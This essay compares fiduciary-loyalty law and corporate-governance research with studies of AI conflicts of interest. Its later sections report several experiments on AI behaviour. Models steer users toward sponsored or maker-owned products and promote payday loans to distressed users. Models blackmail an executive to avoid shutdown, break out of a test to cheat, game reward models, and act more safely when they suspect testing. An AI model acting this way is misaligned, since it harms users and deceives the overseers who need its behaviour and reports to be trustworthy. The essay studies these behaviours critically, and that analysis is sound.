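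*The Effect of Delaware Doctrine on Freezeout Structure & Outcomes* (Restrepo and Subramanian, 2015) describes an earlier study by Subramanian of every buyout of a Delaware company's minority shareholders by its controller in the four years after *Siliconix*. Minority shareholders gained less in tender offers than in mergers, measured by how much more the share price rose when the offer became public than the market's movements would predict. Controllers also used tender offers more often.

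That left open whether tender offers had always paid less, perhaps because controllers chose them for weaker companies. Fernán Restrepo compared the gap between the two routes before and after 2001, a method known as difference-in-differences, and found a gap only after *Siliconix*. This is better evidence than either comparison alone, because a lasting difference between the companies using each route would have produced a gap in both periods.

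In 2005 Leo Strine, then a judge of the Court of Chancery, suggested in *Cox Communications* that both routes should face the same test, essentially the double-approval test that *MFW* later adopted. The suggestion was not binding because Strine was not deciding that point. It was partly a product of this research, since he cited Subramanian's working paper. Subramanian had given an affidavit for the shareholders in the case.

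Restrepo and Subramanian then compared 79 buyouts announced between *Siliconix* and *Cox* with 66 announced between *Cox* and the Court of Chancery's 2013 *MFW* decision. After *Cox*, the difference in shareholders' gains disappeared and the number of tender offers fell. More controllers offered a minority vote, although about half of the mergers still lacked one. The lawyers planning these deals had apparently adjusted to a judge's remark years before any court made it law.

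These samples are small, and a difference is easier to miss in 66 deals than in several hundred. The gap could also have closed because shareholders started to gain less from mergers, rather than more from tender offers. Restrepo and Subramanian nonetheless conclude that the Delaware Supreme Court was right to adopt Strine's approach for mergers in 2014, and that it should do the same for tender offers. They have good evidence of how controllers respond to the rules, but weaker evidence on whether shareholders received a fair price.

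Subramanian argues that the earlier gap not only transferred value from small shareholders to large ones but also caused a lasting loss to society as a whole. Investors who expect a cheap buyout pay less for their shares in the first place, which might offset their own loss. But this also raises the company's cost of capital, so some worthwhile projects may no longer be profitable. *What Europe Can Learn from the Law Economics of Delaware SB 21* (2026) makes this point more generally about controllers who take value from minority shareholders.

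*Judicial Deference, Procedural Protections, and Deal Outcomes in Freezeout Transactions* (Restrepo, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) reported that minority shareholder votes became significantly more common after *MFW* made lenient review available to controllers who offered both protections. A controller who allows a vote may spend months on a deal and then lose, but many accepted that risk for a better chance of having a lawsuit dismissed.

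Controllers became less likely to offer minority shareholders a vote on buyouts after three decisions in 2022 and 2023 unintentionally gave them reasons not to. *Declining MOM Conditions in Freezeout Transactions and the MOOM Alternative* (Restrepo and Subramanian, 2026) reports that the share of buyouts with such a vote fell from about 80 per cent to about 45 per cent. Restrepo and Subramanian think this was a step in the wrong direction, because a committee and a vote together resemble the protections shareholders have when an outside buyer acquires the company. They expect votes to become more common again under SB 21, the 2025 Delaware law that widened the safe harbours for conflicted deals.

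Some controllers may avoid votes for a different reason. An activist investor can buy shares after a deal is announced and threaten to vote it down unless the controller pays more. Restrepo and Subramanian propose addressing this with a vote by a majority of the original minority, so that investors who arrive late to block a deal cannot decide it. A controller who still refused a vote on those terms would find it harder to blame activists.

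The rise and fall suggest that most controllers offer the vote to get lighter review. If so, a safe harbour can change behaviour quickly, but only while it brings a legal benefit.

### Waiving the rule on business opportunities

A director who learns of a promising deal through the company normally has to leave it to the company, under the same principle that cost the *Rukhadze* defendants most of their profits. Since 2000, Delaware has let companies declare in advance that certain opportunities or people fall outside this rule, and other states have followed.

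Companies can have honest reasons to waive a director's duty to offer them business opportunities. Suppose an investment fund owns stakes in three software companies and puts the same partner on all three boards. If somebody offers him a fourth software business, all three companies might claim that he owes it to them. He may refuse to join any board unless the company agrees that he can take such offers to the fund. In *Contracting Out of the Fiduciary Duty of Loyalty*, Rauterberg and Talley (2017) studied these waivers empirically and found that companies were keen to adopt them once the law allowed it. They offer an "efficient contracting" explanation, in which shareholders as well as managers may prefer a duty of loyalty fitted to their own company.

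Widespread use is weak evidence that waivers are good for shareholders, since the people who draft them may be the ones who benefit. Share prices could be a better test, but a company that goes public with a waiver in its charter has no earlier price to compare against. Companies that adopt waivers also differ from those that do not. If fund-backed companies adopt most waivers and also grow faster, the waivers will look beneficial even if they do nothing.

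Eliezer Fich, who has also studied these waivers, says researchers still need to explain why some companies choose to give up the rule. In Drexel LeBow's *Perks and Pitfalls Corporate Opportunity Waivers*, he suggests that board make-up, managers' incentives and the influence of large investors will help determine that choice. If a strong board agrees to a waiver only when it helps, while a weak one agrees because the managers ask, the average effect across all companies mixes two different effects.

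### How investors priced SB 21

The 2025 Delaware law changed the rules for existing companies on a known date, which makes it easier to study. Researchers measured the response with an event study, which compares each company's share price with what it would probably have been without the news. They first estimate how a share normally moves with the market, then calculate the abnormal return for each day around the event:

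abnormal return = R − (a + bM)

where R is the share's return that day, M is the market's return, and a and b come from the share's earlier behaviour. If a share usually moves 1.2 times as much as the market (with a equal to zero) and falls 2.6 per cent on a day when the market falls 1 per cent, its abnormal return is −1.4 per cent. Adding up the abnormal returns over the days around the event gives the cumulative abnormal return.

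*The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform* (Khoo and Tallarita, 2025) compares Delaware companies with the 1,000 largest listed American companies incorporated elsewhere. When SB 21, which loosened the rules on controllers' conflicts, became public, the Delaware companies' share prices fell by about 1.4 per cent relative to the others, or $140 million for a company worth $10 billion. The losses were concentrated in companies with large blockholders and in dual-class companies, where insiders hold shares with extra votes. Khoo and Tallarita conclude that the looser rules harmed investors where minority shareholders were most vulnerable.

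Aaron Dolgoff and Tiago Duarte-Silva of the consultancy CRA reached the opposite conclusion in *Did SB21’s Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). They found that the values of Delaware companies and other companies moved similarly from the bill's introduction onwards. CRA (2025) summarises this as "no discernible effect" on shareholder value.

The findings may be less contradictory than they look. American share prices fell sharply in the weeks after the bill's introduction, for reasons unrelated to Delaware. In a month like that, the share prices of two large groups of companies can easily diverge by a percentage point or two, so a fall of 1.4 per cent would be hard to detect over several weeks. A narrow window around the announcement reduces this noise but makes the result more sensitive to any other news in those days.

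Khoo and Tallarita's better evidence is that, relative to their peers, Delaware companies with large blockholders lost the most. The bill would explain that pattern, and there is no obvious reason why a general fall in the market would produce it. They set the threshold for a large block at 15 per cent of the votes. The law's narrower definition of a controller starts at a third of the votes in most cases, so holders of blocks between 15 per cent and a third are among those it released from scrutiny.

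The size of the effect is harder to accept. Most of SB 21 matters only in companies with a powerful shareholder or a conflicted director. If a fifth of the companies accounted for the whole average loss of 1.4 per cent, each would have lost about 7 per cent, which is a lot for a change in how courts review some of their deals. But SB 21 also limited shareholders' right to inspect company records, as CRA notes, and this applies to all Delaware companies. Share prices reacted to the whole package, so an event study cannot easily separate the effect of the new safe harbours from that of weaker inspection rights, which shareholders use to find out about misconduct.

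The law also wiped out some claims about old deals, like Rutledge's, which may explain part of the fall. Investors could value a company less for losing those claims even if they expected its controller to behave exactly as before.

*What Europe Can Learn from the Law Economics of Delaware SB 21* gives another reason to distrust any single average. Some controllers use their control to pursue a vision for the company when stock market investors are impatient, which may benefit minority shareholders too. Others use it to move value to themselves. Easier approval helps the first kind carry out their plans and the second kind take more. The two event studies do not show how often each will happen, because they measure what investors expected in 2025. Evidence on the deals that controllers actually make under the law will take years to collect.

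### What happens when advisers disclose a conflict

In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest, including the large American reforms of company accounts and finance in 2002 and 2010, relies on disclosure. An experiment by two of them with Don Moore suggests that disclosure can make matters worse.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked participants to estimate the value of jars of coins that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers had a better look and sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the participant's estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. Only some participants were told how their adviser was paid. The experimenters knew what was in the jars, so they could measure how biased each suggestion was. Courts cannot do this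 for most professional advice.

People who learned that their adviser had a conflict of interest did not discount the advice as much as they should have. Advisers who had to disclose their conflict gave more biased advice than those who did not.

A hypothetical example shows how these findings combine. A jar holds $20. An adviser with a hidden conflict suggests $23, and the participant subtracts $1 out of general caution and guesses $22. With disclosure, the adviser suggests $27, and the participant, now suspicious, subtracts $3 and guesses $24. Disclosure has made the participant more sceptical, but the guess is now $4 too high instead of $2.

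A follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), examined two mechanisms that could explain why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. In strategic exaggeration, advisers expect listeners to discount what they hear, so they start higher. In moral licensing, advisers feel that they have given fair warning and are entitled to push harder. In a third experiment, disclosure backfired when the people who received it did not discount the advice enough to cancel the extra bias.

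Discounting conflicted advice is hard even for someone who tries. The patient in Langbein's dentist example may trust the dentist less but still feel pressure to agree, because refusing would now look like an accusation.

In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy also used coin jars, but their advisers had reputations to protect. They found that mandatory disclosure can worsen the problem, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers have to compete for clients. Competition works only if clients can eventually tell good advice from bad. A newsletter's subscribers can check a share price a month later, but the dentist's patient will probably never find out whether her tooth needed the crown.

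Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, accept that the laboratory results are mixed, and that feedback, sanctions and social norms may soften the perverse effects. But they think the favourable experiments often tell us little about real life, because disclosure works best when the set-up makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Participants who know this can ignore him, whereas a doctor usually believes his own recommendation, so his patient has no lie to detect. Cain co-wrote the original experiments, so he is not a neutral judge of the disagreement, but his argument fits the evidence that honest people underestimate their own bias.

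The experiments are a better test of warnings than of informed consent in law. Participants learned how the adviser earned money, but not what he thought was in the jar. Fiduciary consent requires much fuller disclosure. In *Weinberger*, Signal should have revealed its $24 study, which is like requiring the adviser to disclose his private estimate. The participants also had nothing like a solicitor of their own. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against relying on the commission notice in the car-loan cases, but only weak evidence against relying on the full disclosure that a trustee owes before she buys the house.

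### Disloyalty that nobody detects

Research of this kind can reveal disloyalty that never reached a court. If a broker sells an expensive annuity for the commission and the customer never suspects, the low return still appears in the sales records. Bhattacharya and colleagues could therefore estimate what bad advice costs savers as a group without identifying any bad advisers. The fall in the 2001–2005 tender offers was also visible in prices, whether or not anyone sued.

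But these methods measure only differences between groups. If brokers in every state give some equally bad advice, it lowers returns on both sides of the comparison and does not show up in the 25 basis points. That figure measures what the duty achieved, and the harm that remains under the duty could be much larger or close to zero.

Lawsuit counts are no better as a measure. If shareholders bring half as many claims against Delaware controllers in 2027 as they did in 2024, controllers might be behaving better, or the safe harbours might be defeating claims that would once have succeeded. Shareholders with less access to company records might also be missing misconduct they used to find.

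Disloyal conduct can also shift to transactions that researchers don't measure. A broker who can no longer justify an expensive annuity might recommend another product that pays him well, which would look like an improvement in a study of annuities. Fich raises a similar problem about business opportunities. Researchers can see which companies waived the rule, but he says they still need to find out what happens when a fiduciary leaves with an idea, such as whether the fiduciary sells it or starts a company. The original company may not know that it lost an opportunity.

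A family trust is even harder to assess. The trustee sold one house, to herself, and there is no comparison group for the price. Even if researchers collected thousands of such sales and found that trustees underpaid by 4 per cent on average, the children would not know whether their trustee was honest.

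## What conflicts of interest can an AI system have, and can anyone see them?

Strict loyalty rules depend on facts that an outsider can check, such as who bought a house from a trust. Such a rule can apply to an AI system only if someone outside the system can identify the interest that competes with the user's.

Some conflicts of interest are fairly easy to see because the interest belongs to a company. The developer or deployer earns more if the system gives one answer rather than another, and a contract or price list shows this. In other cases, the competing interest would lie in the system itself, because training has left it with an aim that its makers did not choose. No document records such an aim, so an outsider can only identify situations in which it would matter, such as when a model grades its own work.

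### A deal with the seller

Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give an example of a company's interest conflicting with a user's. A user asks an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $450 and $425, and chooses the $450 offer because the agent's company has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty. The user may never learn of the cheaper offer, and the purchase looks like a success to him because he paid less than his limit.

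The agent in this example may be working exactly as its deployer intended. Riedl and Desai therefore treat loyalty as a separate problem from alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* also distinguishes whose interests an agent represents from whether it is aligned. Better training would not help the buyer, because a more obedient agent would carry out the deal with the seller more reliably.

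Commissions are only one source of conflict. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a Stanford policy brief, discusses Amazon's "Buy for Me" agent, which buys products from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving the Amazon app. Amazon gains by keeping shoppers in the app and collecting data on what they buy from competitors, and it could also steer them towards its advertisers. The brief offers no evidence that Amazon does so. It objects that Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against others, and that no rule requires companies to disclose such conflicts in a standard way.

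OpenAI started testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. If a company sells its users' attention to advertisers, it gains when they stay longer. This conflict is harder to identify than a commission, which has an amount and belongs to a particular sale, because an interest in longer conversations bears slightly on every answer. Most experiments so far have dealt with sponsors and AI companies' own products, where a researcher can tell which answer served the company.

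### Steering towards a sponsor

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt, the standing instructions a deployer gives a model before the user writes anything, suggested that the model favour certain airlines that paid the booking company a commission, but did not require it. The user then asked for a recommendation, and the model had two flights to choose from, one of them sponsored and nearly twice as expensive. The researchers picked the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so a model's preference for a particular airline could not explain the results.

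Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 per cent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 per cent. Two other wordings of the instruction made no significant difference. Models recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64 per cent) than to users who seemed poor (49 per cent).

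In a further test, Wu and colleagues varied the commission and the user's wealth, and fitted this equation to each model's choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β(c − s)/w + γrs

where

- s is the price of the sponsored flight and c the price of the cheaper one;
- w is the user's wealth, and r is the commission rate;
- α is the model's general leaning towards the sponsored flight;
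- β measures how much the model responds to the cost to the user, and γ how much it responds to the company's commission.

If the sponsored flight costs $1,300 and the other $600, the extra $700 is 1.75 times the wealth of a user who has $400, but 0.35 per cent of the wealth of one who has $200,000. Most models took the cost to the user into account. They responded much less consistently to the commission, although some already recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly have raised the rate.

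The money a human broker will receive biases him, but the model receives none, and most of its bias appears to come from a sentence in its instructions. An investigator who compared recommendations at commissions of 1 and 20 per cent might find little difference and wrongly conclude that there was no conflict. Reading the system prompt and the company's contracts would be more useful.

In another test, the user had already chosen a flight from a non-sponsoring airline. Every model brought up the sponsored alternative at least some of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. The researchers found no false statements about either flight, but on average the models did not disclose the sponsorship in about 65 per cent of the answers that mentioned the sponsored flight. Claude 4.5 Opus, one of the models least inclined to recommend the sponsored flight, did not disclose it in 98 per cent of such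 answers. A deployer that relied on the model to disclose the sponsorship would seldom have given users even the vague warning that the UK Supreme Court rejected in *Hopcraft*.

When the system prompt told the models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended the sponsored flight less often, though many did not stop. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, frequently more than 90 per cent of the time. A deployer therefore cannot assume that a model will be loyal because the prompt tells it to be.

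Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and on two of OpenAI's older models. The ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time on average. GPT-4o recommended it less often than in the original study, and they think this is probably because OpenAI had changed the model behind that name. If so, a model that passes a loyalty test may need testing again after every update.

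The replication also showed how easily such rates can be mismeasured. A second AI model judged whether each answer recommended the sponsored flight. In the first attempt, the judge used its whole text allowance on reasoning and returned blank verdicts, so the sponsored rate came out at 4.7 per cent. Another mistake made it look as if models almost always disclosed the sponsorship. The published description of the original study would not have warned Maier and colleagues about either error.

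They then tested ways an ordinary user could protect himself. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the sponsored rate fell from 46.9 to 1.0 per cent, and to zero for the two OpenAI models. This is an easy and impressive fix, but it works because the model had information on both flights and the table showed the user both prices. In Riedl and Desai's example, the agent makes the purchase itself, so the user would have to ask for the table beforehand and trust the agent to include the $425 offer.

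A table also does little to help someone who should not be buying at all. In one test, the system prompt told the models to promote payday lenders, and the user described financial distress. The two OpenAI models promoted a payday loan in all 200 trials, and the other ten models did so in 95.8 per cent of theirs.

These experiments measure what models recommend, but Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured what people then choose. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored without telling the participants.

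| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified what was promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

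Participants choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time, so the search page had almost no effect. The last column is an accuracy score that counts participants who noticed nothing as zero. The fall from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent with the labels was not statistically significant. This result fits the coin-jar experiments on disclosure.

The book experiment does not show that the participants were worse off. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were on average as good as the rest. When offered a dollar instead of the book, participants whom the chatbot had persuaded were about as likely to keep the book as the others. About 5 percentage points fewer kept it once they learned which books the chatbot had been promoting. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) makes the general point that a model's choice of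 product does not measure what the user gains or loses. The loss is clearer in the flight experiment, where the user pays almost double for a comparable ticket.

The no-profit rule does not require a loss, but a lawmaker deciding whether to impose such a rule on AI companies would want to know how much harm it prevents. These studies can't show that, because researchers wrote the instructions in all of them. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that there is still little direct evidence on whether AI products already in use shape people's preferences for commercial reasons. It is fairly clear that many models will favour a sponsor when instructed to, but unclear how often companies give that instruction.

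### Favouring the maker's own products

A conflict of interest can arise without a sponsor when the company that made the model also sells something the user might buy. Software developers increasingly let AI agents write programs that rely on outside services for storage, messaging or AI itself, and the agent often chooses the service.

Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, gave models 20 programming tasks that several companies' services could perform equally well. They could not simply count how often a model picked its maker's service, because that service may be everybody's favourite. In one messaging task, every model they tested wrote code for Google's service except Amazon's models, which wrote code for Amazon's. A Google model that picks Google there shows no special loyalty. Their measure therefore subtracts a baseline:

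bias = share of the model's answers that use its maker's services − share of unaffiliated models' answers that use the same services

If a model chose its maker's services in 70 per cent of its answers and unaffiliated models chose them in 50 per cent, the bias would be 20 percentage points. The unaffiliated models came from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which had no ties to any of the services. Six of the ten affiliated models showed a statistically significant bias, and the largest was 18.8 points. The study included no models from Anthropic, and it counted OpenAI's models as affiliated with Microsoft because of the companies' close relationship.

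The bias grew when the models worked as agents and wrote a ten-file project instead of a single piece of code, reaching 39.2 points in the worst case. Early choices also tended to persist. In the most extreme case, when the first file used the maker's service, about 90 per cent of the later files did too, including files for unrelated jobs that had no technical need for it. A customer who later wanted to switch services would have to change all of those files.

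The blog post *The Quiet Bundling* reports tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, on tasks that required an AI model from some company. When free to choose, Claude Code wrote code for Anthropic's models more than 80 per cent of the time, and Codex almost always chose OpenAI's. The researchers then added invented figures that made the rival's product look faster and better documented. Codex mostly switched, but Claude Code still chose Anthropic in 88 per cent of runs.

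They also gave the same tasks to the model inside Claude Code without the product's instructions and tools. That model chose Anthropic 22 per cent of the time, and 16 per cent when the rival looked better. The product included a description of when to use a tool for Anthropic's services. The description did not tell the model to prefer those services, but it seems to have had that effect. Testing the model alone would thus have missed most of the preference, which came from text that a company writes and could show to an auditor.

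Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models to rank AI products and compared the rankings with the products' benchmark scores. Models placed their own company's products an average of 0.2 positions higher than the scores justified, equivalent to one place higher in every fifth ranking. Every company's models did this, and OpenAI's did it most.

In all these cases anybody can look up who made the model and who sells the service, so the conflict is as visible as the trustee's name on the deed. The cause of the bias is much less clear, because a model may favour its maker's services either because the company wanted that or because it learned from more of the maker's documentation than other models did. Under a rule that ignores motive, nobody has to settle which.

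A model's loyalty to its maker can also affect what it tells users about that company. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 of those companies' models to discuss them, using 25 different prompts. They published their plan in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were easier on their own makers than on the other companies. The study found no such evidence for models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

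Finke and Casper's scale of partiality runs from −1, where a model is as hard as possible on its maker and as kind as possible to everyone else, to 1, where it does the reverse. xAI's models scored 0.15, which is larger than it sounds, because a score near 1 would require a model to excuse its maker completely and condemn everyone else every time. In one of the milder-looking examples, Claude Opus 4.7 read a complaint from a customer who had waited over a month for Anthropic to fix a billing error, and advised the user not to change anything significant in his dealings with the company. An honest adviser might have given the same advice. Finke and Casper argue that users cannot detect this bias in normal use, and that finding it takes a large statistical test.

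*Value Leakage* (2026) reports an experiment in which models read a social media post and estimated the chance that systems like today's chatbots would lead to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) by 2035. Only the company tagged in the post varied. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3.2 per cent higher when the post tagged Anthropic. OpenAI's models did not change their estimate when it tagged OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a lower one when it tagged Google. OpenAI's models favoured OpenAI when discussing scandals but not when making forecasts, so finding no bias on one test is weak evidence that a model will show none on another.

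### Aims that nobody chose

Finke and Casper leave open three explanations for what they found. Developers may have deliberately trained the models to protect the company, they may have done so by accident, or the behaviour may be a form of misalignment that emerged in training. If developers did it deliberately, a memo or training file may prove it, but in the other two cases there may be no such evidence.

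Training can leave a model with aims that its developers did not intend. An aim here is only a stable tendency to push events in a certain direction, and the model need not have feelings or be aware of it. Such a tendency may or may not exist, so a fiduciary rule needs something more definite to apply to, and it can use the situation the decision-maker is in. In *Re Skeats's Settlement*, the judge did not need to decide whether the people who had appointed themselves as trustees were good candidates. For an AI system, comparable situations include judging its own output, handling information about its own replacement, and being able to affect how it is scored.

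The first of these is already routine, because developers use AI models to grade other models' answers, both in tests and to produce feedback for training new ones. If a model favours its own answers, its test scores will be too high, and its habits may spread to the models it helps to train. *The Quiet Bundling* contains a close parallel to *Skeats*. The researchers asked the two programming agents to design systems for tasks such as resolving contract disputes, and to name an AI model as the judge. Given a free choice, both nearly always appointed their own model. Even after reading that a competitor was the better choice, Claude Code appointed Claude in 92 per cent of runs, against 7 per cent for the same model without the wrapper.

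A model that favors itself may still be judging fairly. Early studies found that models preferred their own answers, but *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model should prefer its answers to those of a much weaker one. To find bias, researchers have to account for real differences in quality.

The models may also just favour familiar-sounding text, whoever wrote it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on models that graded answers against a checklist, by comparing answers that were equally predictable to the judge model. A ratio above 1 means that the judge favours its own work. Among the most predictable texts, the ratio was 1.48 on a programming test but only 1.03 on a health test, which is almost no bias. On the programming test, it was 1.88 for answers that the judge recognised as its own.

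Recognition may matter because models connect their own name with good qualities. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models favor whatever identity researchers give them, even when assessing job candidates. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also finds that labels sway judges in both directions. The programming agents in *The Quiet Bundling*, however, gave no meaningful advantage to code that carried their own company's name.

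The size of the bias is therefore uncertain and depends on the task. This matters less for a rule about situations, because a developer's records show which model wrote an answer and which one graded it. A rule could require the two to be different without anyone measuring the bias. It would be harder to apply to two models from the same developer, which may have learned from similar data and share the same habits.

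A more alarming situation arises when a model learns it is about to be replaced. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in invented office scenarios. In the best-known one, the model managed a company's email and was told to pursue a business goal. It found messages showing that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96 per cent of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

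Direct instructions not to do such things greatly reduced the blackmail but did not end it. In other versions of the scenario, models also misbehaved when nobody threatened to replace them but the company's plans conflicted with their assigned goal. So the experiments do not show that the models aimed to survive. A model told to promote a goal might resist a shutdown simply because it could not promote the goal afterwards.

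Anthropic acknowledged that the scenarios were artificial. The researchers had removed the harmless options and placed the damaging secret where the model was sure to find it. Anthropic also said it had seen no evidence of this behaviour in real use. The high rates show that the models could act this way under pressure, but not how often they would in an ordinary office. Still, the researchers could describe the dangerous situation precisely without knowing the models' aims. The model had access to the messages of the person deciding its future, and an auditor could check for such access in a list of permissions.

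Scoring creates a similar conflict, because a model that can access the system that grades its work can raise its score without improving the work. Genasci Smith and colleagues recount OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had left a closed test and broken into another company's systems to cheat on the test.

### Looking for the aim itself

If researchers could find out what a model aims at, rules about situations would matter much less. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the most direct test of this so far. The researchers trained a model to have a hidden aim. It learned about a list of supposed flaws in the software that scores AI answers during training, then learned to exploit them, including ones it had not practised on. It usually would not admit this when asked. Four teams who did not know the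 aim then tried to discover it.

Three of the teams succeeded. They could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and their methods included searching the data and analysing patterns of activity inside the model. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, as an ordinary customer can, and it failed.

The result is encouraging for developers, who have the access that the successful teams had, but much less so for users, deployers and courts, who, like the fourth team, do not. The exercise was also easier than a real audit because the researchers had deliberately given the model its aim. The training data contained documents that explained the aim, and the teams knew there was something to find. An aim that arose by accident might have no such documents behind it, and an audit that found nothing could not show whether the model was harmless or the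 auditors had missed something.

Auditors can also watch what a model does in tests, as Anthropic did with its blackmail scenario, but a model may behave differently if it recognises the test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, studied this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained models to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. In tests, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, such as withholding information it should have passed on, at a rate of 13 per cent before the training and 0.4 per cent after it.

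Part of that fall may be misleading. The reasoning that the models wrote before answering sometimes mentioned that the situation looked like a test. In one experimental training run, the share of cases where this happened rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. The researchers also found that the models were less likely to act covertly when their reasoning treated the situation as a test than when it did not.

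Anthropic had seen the same pattern. In a version of the blackmail scenario that prompted the model to consider whether the situation was real, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the trials it concluded were real and 6.5 per cent of those it concluded were tests. These figures come from a different model and experiment, but they can illustrate how far recognising tests could distort a result. If the model took 2 per cent of the trials for tests, the measured blackmail rate would be about 54 per cent. If it took 20.6 per cent for tests, the rate would be about 45 per cent. The model would look safer, although its behaviour in situations it thought real would be the same.

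Researchers could spot this problem only because the models wrote down their suspicions that they were being tested. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its newest model had become harder to monitor. A trustee's letters and accounts describe events that other people witnessed, whereas a model produces the record of its own reasoning. When that record does not mention a test, an auditor cannot rule out that the model recognised one.

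## Should AI companies owe users a duty of loyalty?

An auditor who cannot determine a model's aims can still find out how the company behind it makes money. If an airline pays for a booking assistant to favour it, there is a signed contract and a written instruction to look for. Most proposals for a duty of loyalty in AI therefore bind the developer or deployer. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out in their Stanford brief that software is not a legal person and owns nothing, so a court could not make it pay damages.

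### Information fiduciaries

More than a decade ago, the law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed treating online platforms as "information fiduciaries", bound to their users much as doctors and lawyers are to patients and clients. Their example of disloyalty was Google's behavioural advertising (Goodman 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*). The United States never adopted the proposal.

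In a well-known 2019 objection, Lina Khan and David Pozen argued that a duty of loyalty to users would conflict with the duty a platform's directors owe to the company and its shareholders. A platform that lives on advertising earns more by holding its users' attention and exploiting their data, so a duty to users strong enough to matter would forbid its main business. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, lists two further objections from the same debate, that nobody could enforce such a duty at the scale of a platform and that the fiduciary label might displace stronger measures.

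Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that companies in health care and finance already owe duties to patients and clients, which coexist with their duties to shareholders and sometimes override them. A trust company, for example, has shareholders but must still put the beneficiaries first when it manages their trust. This reply works for a company that charges for its service, but less well for one that gives the service away and sells access to the customer, because that company's income comes from the conflict. Khan and Pozen's objection is therefore strongest against assistants that depend on advertising.

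William Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, explains the proposal's failure differently. He thinks platforms lack three things fiduciary law has always required: a defined purpose, a real delegation of authority by the user, and the vulnerability that comes from trust. Someone who tells an AI agent to find and book a flight has asked the company to do something for her, which someone scrolling through a social media feed has not. Companies also now sell AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions.

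Balkin and Ian Ayres have since proposed that the law treat AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" and govern them by objective standards in place of a state of mind. Judges did much the same for trustees, though trustees do have intentions, which courts cannot prove. Marks agrees with the approach but objects that it assumes an answer to the question of when a company becomes a fiduciary.

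### Which companies would owe the duty

Marks would decide this case by case, based on how the company marketed and designed the system, how the system presented itself in conversation and how users relied on it. The system's own output can create the duty, so if a chatbot tells a lonely user that it is on her side and will look after her interests, its deployer is accountable for that. The deployer does not become her doctor or lawyer, and it owes duties only within what the system undertook to do. Within those limits, it could not take kickbacks, engage in self-dealing or exploit her emotional reliance, and it could not disclaim the duty in its terms of service.

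In *Hopcraft*, the UK Supreme Court considered whether someone had taken on responsibility to act only for another person. This test gives a similar result for many products. An assistant on a shop's website resembles the wine waiter, since everyone can see that it works for the shop. A company that advertises a personal shopper "working only for you" looks much more like a fiduciary.

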